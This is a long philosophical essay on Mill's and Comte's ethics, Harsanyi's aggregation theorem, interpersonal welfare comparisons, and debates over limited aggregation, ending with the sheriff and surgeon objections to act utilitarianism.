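Mill held that some conduct lies between duty and sin, deserving praise although nobody may demand it. In his view, people must not harm others or obstruct those who are harming no one, and they must keep their promises. Blame and punishment exist to enforce these duties. Someone who also gives up innocent pleasures for other people's good deserves gratitude and honour, but those who do not have done nothing wrong.

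Mill also thought that the line between duty and optional kindness moves, and that the domain of duty "is always widening". Anyone who enjoys the advantages of society leads others to expect the kindnesses that have become customary in it, and deserves blame for withholding them without good reason. Suppose that one man in a street starts clearing the snow from his elderly neighbours' paths. He deserves thanks. If every household does it twenty years later, a healthy newcomer who is happy to have his own path cleared but never helps deserves some criticism.

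Mill wrote that there could not be too much altruism beyond duty, so long as it was spontaneous and no external pressure compelled it. He called the idea of achieving everyone's happiness through everyone's sacrifice a contradiction, because if every person feels that he is sacrificing himself, nobody has the happiness that the sacrifices are meant to produce. In his view, society may encourage people to do more than their duty by making devotion pleasant, but not by "making everything else painful".

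Mill still favoured training. He wanted education to cultivate altruism far beyond the point of duty, and he expected that schools would one day again use exercises to teach the young to control their appetites, face danger and put up with pain. He thought teachers should connect a pupil's self-respect, and his wish for other people's respect, with service to humanity. He found it absurd to instruct everyone to pray for two hours a day "for the premeditated purpose of getting his feelings up", but saw nothing ridiculous in the same devotions when a person's own feelings led him to them. It is hard to say where encouragement stops, because a boy who has learned to respect himself only when he is useful will find idleness painful even if no one ever reproaches him for it.

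### The government of thought

Comte considered the intellect the most unruly part of human nature, worse than the selfish instincts. He argued that people owe their minds to Humanity and should therefore use them only for its benefit. The priests would suppress research he considered useless, including the study of any planet invisible to the naked eye. Pupils would accept science on their teacher's authority without being too anxious for proof. Comte thought a hundred volumes were enough for anyone and proposed to destroy most other books. Mill said this was the one thing in Comte's plans that merited real indignation.

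Mill granted that a person who spends great talents on trifles when humanity needs those talents may deserve some discredit. But nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will prove useful. The mathematicians who studied the ellipse in ancient Alexandria could not have foreseen that their work would explain the solar system almost two thousand years later and, soon after, help ships sail safely round the world.

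Under Comte's plan, the law would let anyone publish, and anyone teach who found willing pupils. But a single High Priest would decide where every priest lived and what he did, and could expel him. The priesthood would take in nearly everyone it thought fit to teach, so rivals would start with little public credibility. Mill called this "an elaborate system for the total suppression of all independent thought". Comte would have rejected the description, since he maintained that his followers, unlike their opponents, had given up all beliefs held to be above discussion. The disagreement is largely about whether opinion can silence people as well as law can. Mill had already argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that opinion can do so more effectively, because it reaches further into the details of life.

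### If sacrifice stops feeling like sacrifice

In *Utilitarianism* Mill had recommended Comte's *System* to readers who found it hard to imagine such training succeeding, and said the book had "superabundantly shown the possibility" of giving the service of humanity the power of a religion. This overstated what Comte had done, because he had only described the training. The evidence that it could work came from older religions, which had taught children early and surrounded them with believers. Mill thought a religion of humanity might influence people even more strongly, which was why he worried about freedom. But if he was right about its power, some of his objections to Comte are weaker, because people who had gone through the training might not feel that they were giving anything up.

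Suppose that Nora likes to play the violin alone in the evening, which gives her 5 units of happiness and does nothing for anyone else. She could instead bake a cake for the old man next door, which would give him 3 units and her none. Playing does more good, as Mill would expect. Now suppose that Comte's priests have trained Nora so well that baking for others gives her 5 units and the violin bores her. Baking now produces 8 units in total, and nobody is making her do it. Mill's complaint about felt sacrifice no longer applies, and life in the blockaded town looks pleasant.

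But the priests will have trained the old man as well. He too has lost his taste for whatever health does not require, so the cake gives him nothing. The total is 5, as it was when Nora played the violin, and her pleasure now depends on the mistaken belief that she is doing him good. People who live for others can only benefit someone who still wants something for himself. Comte could fairly reply that there would still be illness and hunger to relieve, and that people could still give one another company, since he never meant to suppress affection. His scheme therefore makes most sense where there is much suffering, as in Paris in 1848, and less sense as it reduces that suffering.

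Nora once knew both pleasures well enough to judge between them by Mill's test of quality. Her training worked by eliminating one of them, so her present preference is weak evidence of which was better. A utilitarian who counts only felt pleasure may not object to this loss, but Mill had reason to, because he also ranked pleasures by quality.

The line between duty and merit gives less protection against demanding duties than it seemed to. If training makes great generosity common, then by Mill's own rule that people come to owe what is customary, it becomes a duty, and anyone on whom the training has not worked deserves blame for falling short. Although Mill could insist that the change be gradual and unforced, he could not claim that duty will always stay modest.

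Mill's objection to Comte's control of thought holds up best, because it applies whether or not people find sacrifice painful. Mill believed that people can be trained to feel conscience about almost anything, so their contentment is no evidence that their teachers chose the right thing. To find out, they would have to examine their feelings and ask whether these do any good. Comte meant to discourage that habit, and without it nobody could tell whether a moral feeling would persist once people analysed it.

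### Did Mill want a controlling religion of his own?

Some scholars think Mill was much closer to Comte than his attack suggests. Hamburger (2001), in *John Stuart Mill on Liberty and Control*, argued that Mill favoured a degree of control over people that is incompatible with liberal ideals. Kumar's *After Hamburger* sets out the argument. Like the French positivists, Mill divided history into settled periods, when people broadly agree, and critical ones, when old beliefs are breaking up. He thought he was living in a critical period. On Hamburger's reading, *On Liberty* was meant to help destroy the selfish morality that Mill saw in Victorian Christianity, so that a religion of humanity could replace it. Liberty, in this view, was a means to that end, and society could give it up once the new morality was in place. Linda Raeder takes a similar view in a book discussed in the Mises Review's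 *The Dark Side of Mill* (2002).

Mill loathed Comte's religion. Liberty Matters' *The Mills and Comte's Religion of Humanity* stresses that he turned sharply against Comte's system after early admiration, and quotes his *Autobiography*, where he calls it the most complete "spiritual and temporal despotism" that any human brain had yet produced. But his rejection of Comte's version doesn't show that he had given up the idea, because in the 1865 essay he presents his modest list of duties as his own view of what "the religion of Humanity" prescribes.

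A better test is what Mill would have let people do to one another. C. L. Ten, in a 2002 reply to Hamburger, accused Hamburger of distorting key passages and confusing kinds of interference that Mill distinguished. Mill lets people avoid a drunkard and tell him why, but not force him to be sober while he harms nobody else. Hamburger had emphasized Mill's wish to control selfishness. Ten answered that selfishness affects other people, so controlling it does not invade anyone's private sphere. Kumar objects that a selfish man merely fails to be generous, which leaves others no worse off. Mill's distinction between duty and merit suggests that each is partly right. Others may blame the newcomer who never shovels snow, because he disappoints a fair expectation, but they may not blame a man who declines to be a hero.

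Kumar at first defended Hamburger's account as the one that fits most of Mill's writings, whatever Mill had secretly intended. In a later thesis, *Reassessing J. S. Mill’s Liberalism*, Kumar (2006) found the fully illiberal version unsustainable, mainly because Mill had learned from the German writer Wilhelm von Humboldt to see individuality as the highest source of happiness. Kumar instead distinguishes a person's desires from his wishes about which desires to have. On this reading, Mill would let others influence a drinker's wish to be a different sort of man, but not take away his drink. This keeps Mill among the liberals, but as Kumar had admitted in the earlier article, it leaves room for a great deal of influence. Comte's priests, too, were supposed to work by persuasion before anything else.

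In *On Liberty*, Mill predicts that as mankind improves, more and more doctrines will pass beyond dispute. This supports Hamburger's reading, since it sounds like the settled faith of a new religion. But Kumar notes that Mill regarded the end of real debate as a loss, and wanted people to invent counter-arguments so that they would remember the grounds for their beliefs. Mill was far from Comte here, who thought it rather desirable that even scholars should forget the proofs and keep only the results.

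## The strengths and limits of adding up welfare

A utilitarian has to work out what Humanity needs by adding up how each option affects each person's welfare, whereas Comte's priests would have told everyone what it needed. Most of what people admire in utilitarianism, and much of what repels them, comes from this addition.

Addition gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's, because the total is the same whoever contributes each part of it. It also takes account of how many people benefit, so a flood barrier that protects 400 homes counts for twice as much as one that protects 200. Anyone who adds must also state trade-offs openly. For example, a county might have money for either a night ambulance that would save two lives a year or road repairs that would prevent 200 broken wrists. To compare them, an official has to say how many broken wrists are as bad as a death. If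 the answer is more than 100, the ambulance does more good. Opponents can dispute that figure and work out how much it would have to change to reverse the decision. A councillor who decides by instinct makes the same trade-off without giving a figure that others can check.

None of this shows that adding is the right way to combine people's welfare. Someone could count strangers equally and still consider only whoever is worst off, or give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bentham's procedure relies on addition, but Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never explained why we should add.

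### Mill's proof

Mill argued for the general happiness in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He admitted that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense, so he offered considerations that might persuade. He wrote that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. He concluded that each person's happiness is good for that person, because each person desires it, and that the general happiness is "therefore, a good to the aggregate of all persons". Mill then argued that people desire nothing except happiness for its own sake. He accepted that a miser may love money, or a good man virtue, for its own sake, but held that it has then become part of his happiness.

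Critics objected to Mill's comparison with sight. "Visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" means that it is worth desiring, and people desire many things that aren't. Mill's defenders reply that he treated desire only as evidence. His "therefore", which moves from each person's happiness to the general happiness, is harder to defend. If five bidders at an auction each want to own a painting, it doesn't follow that each wants all five to own it. Mill explained in an 1868 letter to Henry Jones that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good. He did not mean that each person's happiness is a good to everybody else.

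The letter clears Mill of a blunder but doesn't justify adding up happiness. Even if A's happiness and B's happiness are both good, it may not be an improvement to take 3 units from A and give 4 to B. A utilitarian needs to show that it is. Greaves complains that Mill was not even explicit about summing. Mill came closer in a footnote to his fifth chapter, where he stated clearly, but without argument, that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable whoever feels them, and that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to other measurable quantities.

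Priestley (1985), in *Mill's Utilitarianism*, finds another unstated premise in Mill's argument, that people should always do whatever has the most desirable consequences. Without it, the claim that only happiness is desirable as an end implies nothing about how people should act.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for adding up welfare by deriving the sum from premises that do not mention one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think this derivation may be the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century, and suspect that moral philosophers neglected it because of the mathematics.

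The theorem concerns prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to rank prospects. It rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both A and B does not change which is better.
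- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

If a ranking satisfies these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Expected utility is calculated like expected happiness, by weighting each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

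Harsanyi assumed that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each individual satisfies the axioms, and that the overall moral ranking does too. (He wrote of preferences, but later philosophers usually restate the theorem in terms of what is good.) He connected the rankings by a Pareto condition, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these premises it follows that the overall ranking goes by

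W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and so on for all n people. Harsanyi's 1955 version used a weaker Pareto condition that covered only ties, so it did not guarantee that the weights were positive.

A case with two people shows why individual utilities are added. Dora and Emil both have worn-out knees. Each could have an operation, physiotherapy or no treatment, and for both of them the operation is best and no treatment is worst. Suppose the operation has utility 1 for each of them and no treatment has utility 0. For Dora, physiotherapy is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the operation and a 30 per cent chance of no treatment, so its utility is 0.7. For Emil, it is only as good as a 50 per cent chance of each, so its utility is 0.5. On the overall scale, suppose that operations for both are worth 1, no treatment for either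 is worth 0, and an operation for only one of them is worth 0.5, whoever gets it.

To work out how good physiotherapy for both is, we can start with physiotherapy for Dora and nothing for Emil. This is as good for Dora as a 70 per cent chance of the operation, and Emil gets nothing either way. So by the Pareto condition it is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 overall. By the same reasoning, physiotherapy for Emil alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

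Suppose a coin toss decides who gets physiotherapy. In a shared toss, heads gives it to both of them and tails gives it to neither. In a split toss, heads gives it to Dora alone and tails to Emil alone. Each of them has an even chance of physiotherapy under either toss, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good. Physiotherapy is worth 0.35 when only Dora gets it and 0.25 when only Emil does, so the split toss is worth the average, 0.3. The shared toss is worth half as much as physiotherapy for both, so physiotherapy for both must be worth 0.6. This equals the weighted sum 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 and is more than the 0.5 that a single operation is worth.

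The argument reaches a sum of Dora's and Emil's good without assuming one at the start, because the Pareto condition applies to each person's prospects separately, regardless of how their outcomes are connected. Anyone who values equality has a reason to object to this, since the shared toss always leaves Dora and Emil equal and the split toss never does. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized the axioms for the overall ranking. With the weights above, giving Dora the operation scores 0.5, and so does tossing a coin for it, though most people think the coin is fairer to Emil.

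Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the same people exist whatever we do. Comparing populations of different sizes by their total welfare leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Temkin (2009) gives this as one example of the problems with adding welfare across lives.

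### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, but the numbers in the theorem are based on how good various gambles are for a person, and its premises do not guarantee that these numbers measure welfare.

In the knee example, if utility is the square root of welfare, physiotherapy gives Dora 0.49 of the welfare that the operation would give her, and gives Emil 0.25. Physiotherapy for both then produces 0.74 units of welfare, while one operation produces 1. Someone who adds welfare should therefore pay for the operation, although the theorem's sum is higher for physiotherapy. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a simpler case. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have the same total as one person with 10 and another with none, but the square roots add up to about 4.5 for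 the equal pair and 3.2 for the unequal one, which makes the theorem's sum prioritarian.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Sen's verdict that Harsanyi's result is "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a convenient way to write down a ranking. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it much. Harsanyi never really answered it, but accused Sen of camouflage for using a person's utility numbers to choose policies while refusing to call them that person's welfare.

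Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup" and thinks that Harsanyi was right to miss Sen's point. She compares welfare to the size of a box. One box can clearly be bigger than another, but "twice as big" might refer to the length of its sides, the area of a face or its volume. She argues that before economists developed expected utility theory, calling one gain in welfare twice another similarly had no definite meaning. In her view, Harsanyi gave it one reasonable precise meaning, so there was no other quantity he could have confused with it.

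However, a storm decides who gets an operation. Without thinking about gambles, Dora might judge that going from no treatment to physiotherapy would improve her life less than going from physiotherapy to the operation. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe how to build one scale of welfare from such judgements and another by asking how long a time in one state is worth a year in a better one. If the scales give different results, anyone adding up welfare has to argue for using one rather than another, regardless of what "welfare" meant in 1861.

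Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. Anyone who accepts the premises and treats people impartially must take the same attitude to gambles with one person's welfare as to unequal distributions among several people. The plain utilitarian sum follows only if an even chance of doubling a person's welfare or losing it all is exactly as good for that person as keeping it. Most people would find that gamble reckless. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of this neutrality towards risk, but it is weak support for the utilitarian sum. On the theorem's premises everyone must share a single attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out from the others because of its symmetry.

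Harsanyi's premises also don't guarantee that everyone's welfare has equal weight. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012), Weymark calls Harsanyi's results "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves agrees that the premises alone yield nothing stronger. If Dora's weight were 0.8 and Emil's 0.2, physiotherapy for both would be worth 0.66 and an operation for Dora alone 0.8. To rule out unequal weights, we need a principle that outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This principle makes sense only if we can compare Dora's welfare with Emil's.

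### Imagining other lives

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, begins with a man who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy the concert most. He has to compare how much each friend would gain. A utilitarian needs comparisons of this kind, but does not need to know which friend is happier to begin with. Anyone who wants to help the worst off does need to know that.

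Some economists, most influentially Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, denied that such comparisons have any clear meaning, because we have direct access only to our own minds. Harsanyi replied that people's satisfaction depends on their circumstances and on psychological characteristics formed by their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws govern this for everybody, the friends' enjoyment differs for reasons we could in principle discover. He wrote satisfaction as V(A, R), where A is a person's resources, R is that person's characteristics and V represents the laws. Nobody knows V, so we have to use our own rough estimate. Harsanyi expected large mistakes about people from very different backgrounds, and he saw no way to tell whether the admirers of some obscure abstract art really enjoyed it or deceived themselves. He thought few decisions depended on such cases. This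 seems optimistic, because health services routinely have to compare the welfare of people in very different circumstances, and people who can walk often rate life in a wheelchair lower than wheelchair users do.

Estimating V(A, R) for somebody else relies largely on cognitive empathy. Herold (2014), in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation*, discusses the philosopher R. M. Hare's example of a man who wants to play his trumpet next door to someone who hates the sound. If the player imagines himself next door with his own tastes, he will conclude that the neighbour will enjoy the music. He has to imagine being there with the neighbour's tastes instead.

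Hare tried to derive utilitarianism from this exercise. He held that a moral judgement expresses what the speaker prefers all things considered, and that it must still apply if the speaker and the other person changed places. He also claimed that anyone who fully imagines another's suffering acquires an equally strong preference about what should happen if he were in that position. The trumpeter then has both preferences and can weigh them as he would any others he holds. If his wish to play has strength 4 and the neighbour's wish for quiet has strength 7, he should put the trumpet away.

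Herold reports objections to Hare's claim about imagination. Bernard Williams remarked that if his house caught fire, he would want to escape more than almost anything. His present wish to take precautions is much weaker, and it would be irrational for it to be as strong. Richard Brandt pointed out that vividly imagining thirst does not make a person thirsty. Herold adds that imagining having a rapist's desires does not make him want anyone to satisfy them. Hare could answer that these people have not imagined fully, but this reply comes close to making his claim true by definition.

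A utilitarian does not need Hare's claim, however. The trumpeter has to know that the neighbour's wish has strength 7, but he does not have to feel it at all. Cognitive empathy is therefore enough to supply the figures for the sum.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a method that relies less on imagination. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed it, and it measures happiness by the smallest increase a person can notice. If a concert would raise one friend's happiness by thirty noticeable steps and another's by ten, the first friend should get the ticket. But this assumes that a barely noticeable step is worth the same to everyone, and to defend that assumption we would again have to consider what those steps are like for different people.

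Harsanyi had used the same exercise in an earlier argument, in which a rational observer chooses as though she had an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes. In the knee example, she would have an equal chance of being Dora, at 0.7, or Emil, at 0.5, so physiotherapy for both is worth 0.6 to her, as before. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, used a similar device, but he thought people who did not know who they would be should make the worst position as good as possible.

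### Are people like parts of one life?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons. A sensible person accepts a painful hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache. Utilitarians, he thought, extend this reasoning to a whole society, as though its members were stages in a single life. But if one woman endures the hour at the dentist and another is spared the toothache, the first woman gets no benefit from her pain.

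This criticism applies to Harsanyi's observer and to Hare, whose trumpeter turns the neighbour's preferences into his own, but not to the 1955 theorem, which keeps Dora's and Emil's rankings separate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk even describe the theorem's Pareto condition as an expression of ethical individualism. Rawls could still reply that the theorem leads to the same kind of sum, under which Emil may lose a great deal so that others can gain.

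In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2025) uses Rawls's phrase against critics of adding up welfare. Chappell argues that separate people have independent value, so torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, and anyone who denies this treats the other four as if they hardly mattered. This is convincing against anyone who thinks numbers are irrelevant, but Rawls's objection does not depend on that view. Temkin questions Rawls's objection for a different reason. He suspects that the influence of Rawls and the philosopher Robert Nozick led many people to misdiagnose what is wrong with adding, because it may also go wrong within a single life. For example, an extremely long life with a slight daily itch might be better than a life of ordinary length that includes a year of agony, however many itches the long life contains.

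### Should the numbers count?

Some philosophers deny that the number of people matters in itself. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Unlike in Daniels's example of the tablets, all six will certainly die without the drug. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person the same chance. He argued that many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". In the same way, nobody suffers five deaths, because each of the six stands to lose only his own life.

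Five deaths can be worse than one because they are five losses, each of them terrible for someone. This holds even though Taurek is right that no one person suffers the total. Tossing a coin also gives each person only a 1 in 2 chance of survival. If the six had to agree on a rule before learning who needed how much of the drug, a rule of saving the larger group would give each of them a 5 in 6 chance. Taurek could answer that they already know who needs how much, and that the one person has no reason to consent to a rule under which he will die.

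T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offered a way to take the number of people into account without adding anything up. If one life is at stake on each side, neither person's claim prevails. When a second person joins one side, her claim should break the tie, because she could fairly complain if the rescuer decided as though she were not there.

### The transmitter room

Scanlon did not think that many people's small harms could add up to outweigh one person's large harm. In his example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on the arm of a worker, Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits until it ends. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once,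 whether one million, five million or a hundred million people are watching. On his theory, people must be able to justify a principle to each person individually, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

If we judge by total welfare, the size of the audience matters. Suppose the hour of shocks reduces Jones's welfare by 100,000 units and the interruption reduces each viewer's by a hundredth of a unit. One million viewers would lose 10,000 units between them and five million would lose 50,000, so the station should rescue him. A hundred million would lose 1,000,000, so it should leave him there. The two losses are equal at ten million viewers. A utilitarian can point out that real viewers would be appalled to learn why the broadcast had continued, and that the station would struggle to recruit technicians afterwards. This is probably true, but if the audience is large enough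 and the secret is kept well enough, the total still favours leaving Jones there.

Perhaps no amount of football could make the hour of shocks worthwhile for Jones himself. Mill allowed for something like this when he said that people would not give up certain pleasures for any quantity of others. One person's enjoyment of football could level off long before it was worth such an hour. A hundred million viewers, however, have a hundred million separate enjoyments, and there is no limit on their total. Rawls's complaint has real force here because adding across people lets us justify an exchange that nobody would accept within their own life.

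A general refusal to add up small benefits has a drawback too. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) quotes Parfit's example of such a refusal, the claim that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people one more minute each. Suppose a community of a million people acts on this claim once for each member. Everyone gains a year from the choice made in their favour but loses a minute from each of the others. A million minutes is about 1.9 years, so everyone dies almost a year sooner than if the community had chosen the minutes. The argument depends on each person having a turn at receiving the larger benefit, whereas Jones's viewers will never be the ones under the transmitter.

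The same difference weakens another defence of adding. Alastair Norcross argued that enough very small harms can outweigh any harm, and compared this with our acceptance of speed limits that lead to deaths for the sake of convenience. But drivers at least share both the convenience and the danger. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, also calls the analogy dubious and finds a false assumption in Norcross's main argument.

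### From scalding to discomfort in small steps

The most direct argument for unlimited addition proceeds by small steps. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, a blogger writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026) begins with one person in agony in water at 200 degrees. It would surely be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, since none of them could feel the difference, and worse still for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98 degrees. Repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous crowd in slightly uncomfortable baths. If each step makes things worse, this outcome is worse than one person's agony.

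If the scale is Fahrenheit and a bath becomes merely uncomfortable at 110 degrees, the chain has 9,000 steps and ends with a number of people that has 18,000 zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. This doesn't refute the argument, but it means our reaction to the conclusion may be poor evidence, especially because people's feelings hardly respond to very large numbers.

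Rejecting the conclusion requires denying either that every step makes things worse or that "worse than" is transitive. One commenter on the post denied the first claim, arguing that a trillion radio waves will never knock an electron loose as one gamma ray can, and that the nervous system likewise handles a speck of dust and torture through different kinds of nerve fibre. But the physical comparison shows only that no number of specks produces agony in anybody, which the blogger never disputed. A better objection would be that there is a sharp boundary between discomfort and agony, because crossing it would make a large difference even if the temperature barely changed. However, people don't notice such a boundary when a bath gets too hot.

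Denying transitivity is also awkward. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each exchange and end up three pence poorer with the option he started with. The blogger admits that philosophers have devised decision rules to avoid this, but thinks those rules make a person's choice depend on irrelevant facts about earlier or later offers.

### Adding only the claims that matter

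Many philosophers want to add up welfare in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a principle he first proposed in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches can.

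To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve has us imagine ourselves in a person's place, with as much concern for herself as morality permits and the concern for strangers that it requires. Her claim counts if she could then put it ahead of the strongest competing one. Someone facing paraplegia may use her only dose of a medicine on herself even though a stranger will die without it, but someone with a headache may not. A football fan could not insist on watching fifteen minutes of the match while Jones receives shocks, so on this principle the station should rescue Jones however large the audience is. Voorhoeve calls this exercise sympathy, but it uses cognitive empathy and does not require sharing anyone's actual feelings. It also presupposes moral judgements about how selfish people may be.

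The principle matches what many people think. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and members of a European philosophers' mailing list. About 64 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 per cent said that neither could, and only 4 per cent gave the utilitarian answer that both could. He warns that people interested in the question were probably more likely to reply. Zhang (2024) reaches a similar view in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, arguing that person-by-person moral reasoning of Scanlon's kind, properly applied, leads us to count numbers in some conflicts and not in others.

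Under Voorhoeve's principle, every step in the chain of baths can make things worse, because people in water at 199.99 degrees clearly have relevant claims against someone at 200. The principle instead blocks the comparison between the ends of the chain. Voorhoeve accepts the drawback that the priority between two options can then depend on which other options are available.

### Horton's objection

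Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argued that every limited aggregation view faces a fatal dilemma. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains the dilemma with four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. He stipulates that two cases of any harm balance one case of the next more serious harm. A harm is relevant to a more serious one only if it is no more than two places below it, so of these harms only the loss of a finger is irrelevant to a death.

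| Choice | Whom a limited aggregationist saves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One life or five limbs | Five limbs | Four limbs balance one life |
| 100 people from paraplegia or 1,000 fingers | 1,000 fingers | 400 fingers balance 100 cases of paraplegia |
| One life or 1,000 fingers | One life | Fingers are irrelevant to a life |
| 100 people from paraplegia or five limbs | 100 people from paraplegia | They are more numerous and face a worse harm |

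Suppose a hospital merges its wards and can either save the dying man and prevent paraplegia in the 100 people, or save the five limbs and the 1,000 fingers. If we combine the winning options in the first two rows of the table, it should save the limbs and fingers. If we combine those in the last two rows, it should save the life and prevent the paraplegia, even though the patients are the same.

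Hart uses a hospital case to argue against some versions of limited aggregation. A hospital is about to help a dying man instead of 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Then 100 people threatened with paraplegia arrive on the dying man's ward, and five people threatened with the loss of a limb join the finger patients. These versions imply that the hospital should now switch to the finger ward, although the dying man's ward has gained more patients with worse conditions. Hart holds that the hospital must save the life and prevent the paraplegia. He thinks that requiring the switch is devastating for any view that does so, but that limited aggregationists can avoid such views.

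They cannot avoid the inconsistency between the rows, but Hart thinks they can accept it. A bookend is worth more as one of a pair, and a football team of weaker players may still win because they play well together. Similarly, a threat to someone's life changes whether a lost finger counts. This makes the view coherent, but still awkward to apply. A hospital may save different patients if it decides ward by ward than if it makes a single decision for the whole building, and it is hard to see why who is saved should depend on how its committees divide the work.

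Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, extended his attack to cases with risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replied that similar arguments work without risk. Wu thinks they show that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about choices over time, and that limited aggregationists have good reason to reject those principles.

Bentham's Bulldog also borrows an argument about risk from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Imagine N inhabited planets. On each one, someone can either spare the whole population a stubbed toe or take a 1 in N chance of saving one person from torture. If N is large enough, it seems absurd to take the chance. If sparing the toes is better on each planet, it also seems better across all of them. But taking the chance on every planet would save one person from torture on average, so enough stubbed toes are worse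 than torture.

A limited aggregationist can refuse to combine the verdicts for separate planets, just as Hart refuses to combine the verdicts for separate wards. Refusing is harder in the case of the planets because, unlike bookends and footballers, they do not affect one another. The limited aggregationist would have to say that torture in one galaxy can make a stubbed toe in another irrelevant, which is less believable than anything Hart says about hospitals.

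Someone who adds up everyone's welfare could still justify rescuing Jones, and one way would be to make the exchange rate much steeper. If an hour of shocks is ten billion times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football, no audience on earth is large enough to outweigh it. But people's own choices do not fit that rate, which would mean that a fan should give up fifteen minutes of the match to avoid a risk of more than 1 in 10 billion of such an hour. Fans who drive to a stadium accept perhaps a 1 in a million risk of something at least as bad, for a match six times as long as the interruption. This suggests a rate of at most about six million to one. On Harsanyi's method, we add up rates like these, and at six million to one a hundred million viewers outweigh Jones.

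## Rights that stand in the way of the greater good

Equipment fell on Jones by accident, and the television station only had to decide how soon to help him. But anyone who judges acts by total welfare must also be willing, at least in principle, to harm an innocent person deliberately when this helps others enough. Many critics consider this the worst feature of utilitarianism. They usually say such acts are wrong because the victim has rights.

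### The sheriff and the surgeon

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey described the best-known case in a short 1963 note. A riot is about to break out in a small town and will kill, say, 200 people. The sheriff can prevent it only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In a similar case in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), a mob holds five hostages, and a judge can save them only by hanging a man for a crime he did not commit.

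In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he sympathises deeply but refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said it would be impermissible for the surgeon to take them anyway.

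We can set out the objection to utilitarianism in five steps:

1. According to act utilitarianism, it is right to do whatever produces the most welfare.
2. In some possible cases, killing an innocent person produces the most welfare, even after we count every side effect.
3. So if act utilitarianism is true, it is right to kill an innocent person in those cases.
4. It is wrong to do so in at least some of them.
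5. So act utilitarianism is false.

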